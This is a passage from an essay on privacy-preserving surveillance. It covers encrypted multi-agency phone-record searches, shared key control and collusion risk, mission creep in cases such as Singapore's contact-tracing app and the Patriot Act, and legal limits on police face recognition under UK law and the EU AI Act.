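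A bank robbery case shows how this could work. The FBI was looking for people who had robbed three banks, so it obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near the banks at the relevant times. Only one phone had been near all three. It belonged to one of the robbers, but the FBI had also collected the numbers of about 149,999 innocent people. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, describe a faster version of an existing method that could have found the robber's phone without revealing the others. It works like this with three agencies:

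1. A shared store holds the phone numbers, encrypted so that nobody can read them unless all three agencies use their private keys. The encryption includes a random element, so the same number looks different in each list and nobody can match the entries yet.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a new one with a temporary key. The new layers have no random element. When all three agencies have finished, identical phone numbers look identical, though nobody can read them.
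3. The agencies compare the lists and count the entries that appear in all of them.
4. If the number of matches is much larger than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key. The results then stay unreadable until the agencies agree on a narrower search. Otherwise they use their keys together to decrypt only the matching entries.

The agencies can add their new layers in any order because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result whichever power comes first. Each agency raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. As a small example, suppose the phone number is 5, the prime is 23 and two of the secret powers are 3 and 7. Raising 5 to the power 3 gives 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and raising 10 to the power 7 then leaves 14. Using the power 7 first leaves 17, and raising 17 to the power 3 also leaves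 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work backwards to the secret powers.

The search took 10.5 minutes for 150,000 encrypted entries, compared with almost two hours for the earlier version. If search time grew in proportion to the number of entries, searching one entry for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would take about 400 days on the same three servers, or ten hours with a thousand times the computing power. The extra computing that encryption requires is therefore no great obstacle to simple searches like this one.

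The method protects innocent people only if the search is narrow enough. Suppose a city has a million phones and each of the three lists contains a random 5% of them. About 125 phones would appear on all three lists by chance. The agencies could see that number before they decrypted anything, which would give them a reason to stop.

Segal and colleagues also adapt the idea to searches of a suspect's contacts. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search three steps out from one suspect reaches about 27,000 people. Their method keeps those people's phone numbers encrypted while agencies compare them with another list, and reveals only the matches. It also doesn't trace connections through numbers with very many contacts, because otherwise a suspect who called a popular pizza restaurant would be linked to all its other customers.

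Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts. Applied to the bank case, they are:

- Input privacy: the agencies can search the phone records without reading them.
- Output privacy: the result does not let them work out anything else about the other phones.
- Input verification: they can check that the records really came from the phone companies.
- Output verification: an auditor can check that they ran the approved search.
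- Flow governance: nobody can change the search or decrypt the results alone.

Segal and colleagues' method is strong on privacy and shared control but weaker on verification, because it assumes that everyone follows the agreed steps.

The same approach could help governments that monitor materials rather than people. Suppose a dangerous project requires a specific DNA sequence, machine and unusual chemical. Each supplier could keep its customer list encrypted, and the authorities would learn only the names of customers who had bought all three. Many of those people would be legitimate researchers, but investigators could contact them without learning what every other biologist had bought.

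### What cryptography cannot decide

Encryption can hide the innocent entries in a search, but it cannot ensure that the search is a good idea. Agencies could look for people who had been near three banks or near three protests, and the encryption would work equally well for both. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious organisation could protect everyone's data perfectly and still use what it learned to manipulate people, and they ask for whom the flow of information is supposed to be ideal.

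In 2021, Apple announced software to compare photographs being uploaded to its online storage with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 of its photographs matched. A fingerprint would count only if child safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it. Critics feared that governments would order Apple to look for political images as well. Apple promised to refuse, but it dropped the plan in 2022 and later acknowledged that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. The two-country rule would have been a real safeguard, although two governments with similar enemies might still have agreed on what to add.

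Secrecy makes it harder to control what the system looks for. Segal and colleagues follow an "openness principle", which requires public, unclassified rules for any search that uses private information about people who are not suspects. The details of a particular investigation can stay secret. But outsiders can't judge a search for dangerous DNA sequences without seeing the list of sequences, and publishing that list could help an attacker.

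Garfinkel describes a partial solution. An agency could commit to a search rule in a form that outsiders cannot read and the agency cannot secretly change later. It could then use a technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show the public that it was still using that rule, and that the rule had certain properties, such as treating different groups equally. Someone trustworthy would still have to examine the rule before approving it, because the proof would not prevent a bad choice of rule at the start.

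The bank search also had an unusually clear target, since a phone either is or isn't on all three lists. Software looking for someone making a virus would raise many false alarms, and each one would expose an innocent person's video. Analysing encrypted video would also take much more computing power than comparing phone numbers. Trask and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption, one way of calculating with encrypted data, needs heavy computation even for relatively simple tasks.

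Shared control works only if the parties really are independent. Suppose each agency has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the system and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a justified search. If their decisions are independent, the results depend on how many of them have to consent:

| Consent needed | Chance that enough agencies agree to abuse | Chance that they block a justified search |
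|---|---|---|
| One agency alone | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Requiring keys from four of five agencies looks better on both counts than requiring them from all three. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance that one leader gains control of every agency, the risk of abuse is at least 2 per cent, however many keys there are. Segal and colleagues suggest three agencies to match the three branches of government, but this protects people only where those branches restrain one another.

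They point out that if all the agencies colluded, the result would be no worse than ordinary surveillance without their method. That is true of phone records, which companies keep anyway, but a Panopticon would create recordings of people's homes that nobody would otherwise have. If the key-holders colluded, people would be much worse off than if the system had never existed.

Nielsen wants to go further and develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberties at least as well as today's laws do. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards where not. He doesn't claim to know how to build it. He is encouraged that there are obvious things to improve, since most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, rarely divides work among people with different motives,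 and often faces no effective competition.

Nielsen is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA have apparently done so little harm to individuals, given how much they know. But that may be because they operate in countries with courts, elections and a free press. If so, we can learn little from their record about how a world authority without those restraints would use the same information. He also says that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, which makes competition difficult. Several independent auditors could compete to find abuses in one system, but they would need the power to publish what they found.

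### Keeping the system on standby

Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, offers an objection to Bostrom's idea of keeping the system on standby. He imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez argued that even if officials obeyed the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if a later government wanted to use them against the public. Bostrom himself calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

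The risk of abuse grows with each change of government, because the founders' good character affects only the first term. If each new government had a 2 per cent chance of being willing to turn the system on its opponents, the chance that at least one of the next 25 would be willing is about 40 per cent over a century of four-year terms.

The Netherlands had a much simpler system before the Second World War. Its population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, a much higher share than in France or Belgium. Historians consider the registers only one of several reasons for the difference. In March 1943 members of the resistance blew up the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only a fraction of the cards.

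If the register had been encrypted so that reading it required several people's keys, any one keyholder could have made it unreadable in seconds by destroying their key, provided there were no copies. But an invader who captured a working Panopticon would also have the cameras and could start collecting new data right away.

Mission creep, the spread of a system to new purposes, can happen without an invasion. Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing app stored encrypted data on people's own phones, and a minister promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. Nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined the programme by January 2021, when the government admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. The police could obtain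 the data even though the encryption had not failed, because the minister's promise was not legally binding.

Something similar happened after the attacks of September 2001. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks later, widened the power of US federal agents to search a property and tell the owner afterwards. In the year to September 2013, they made 11,129 requests for such warrants or extensions, and only 51 concerned terrorism. Politicians had presented the measure mainly as a defence against terrorists, but agents were routinely using it to investigate drugs. This was legal, because Congress had never limited the power to terrorism.

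Bostrom expects ordinary uses, such as targeted advertising and preventing child abuse, to encourage more intrusive surveillance. Such uses would also make it hard to keep a standby system switched off. If a child disappeared, officials would have to explain to her parents why they would not turn on cameras that might find her. Even if each exception were reasonable, together they could lead to an emergency system being used every day.

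Governments do sometimes dismantle surveillance. Britain scrapped its identity card scheme after the 2010 election and destroyed the register behind it within a year. The United States ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2015. But the British scheme had issued only about 15,000 cards, and the American programme had lasted about 14 years and ended only after Edward Snowden revealed its scale. Sanchez's objection is therefore strongest for a system that is large, secret and useful to many officials, and a global Panopticon would be at least large and useful.

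Automatic expiry would help a little. The US Congress put an end date on the law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines forced legislators to debate the programme but did not end it. Under a stricter design, the system would shut down unless several independent key-holders agreed to renew it every year. This would prevent it from continuing through inertia, but it would also let a few key-holders disable the world's defence against catastrophe, and plotters would know when the keys expired.

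Even a well-designed system could do harm because, as Bostrom notes, it might inspire others to build surveillance systems without the same democratic safeguards. For example, a dictator could install the same cameras without any key-holders.

### Legal limits on face recognition

In Britain, police face recognition spread before Parliament passed any law written for it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. The system deleted the details of people who did not match the watch list, and in that respect resembled Garfinkel's sniffer dog. The court objected that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. Police forces then tightened their policies and kept using the technology. By the time the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework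 in December 2025, police had scanned millions of faces.

The European Union has a stricter law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using AI to identify people remotely in public places in real time, with some exceptions. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can begin without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if the request is refused. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

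Police may use these systems only to confirm the identity of particular people they are looking for, so the High-tech Panopticon would be illegal. The Act also bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. This ban would rule out some forms of predictive AI policing, but not software that helps officers assess evidence of an actual crime.

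In 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law, aimed at the Budapest Pride march, that allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned events. Attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes the Act lists, and legal experts argued that using face recognition this way could violate the Act. The march went ahead in June with at least 100,000 people by most estimates. The police later said they would take no action against those who attended, perhaps more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

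The ban also has gaps. Police can search recorded video under looser rules, so a camera network that is not allowed to identify everyone live can still help police identify them later. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency could build Turchin's AI police without breaking it.
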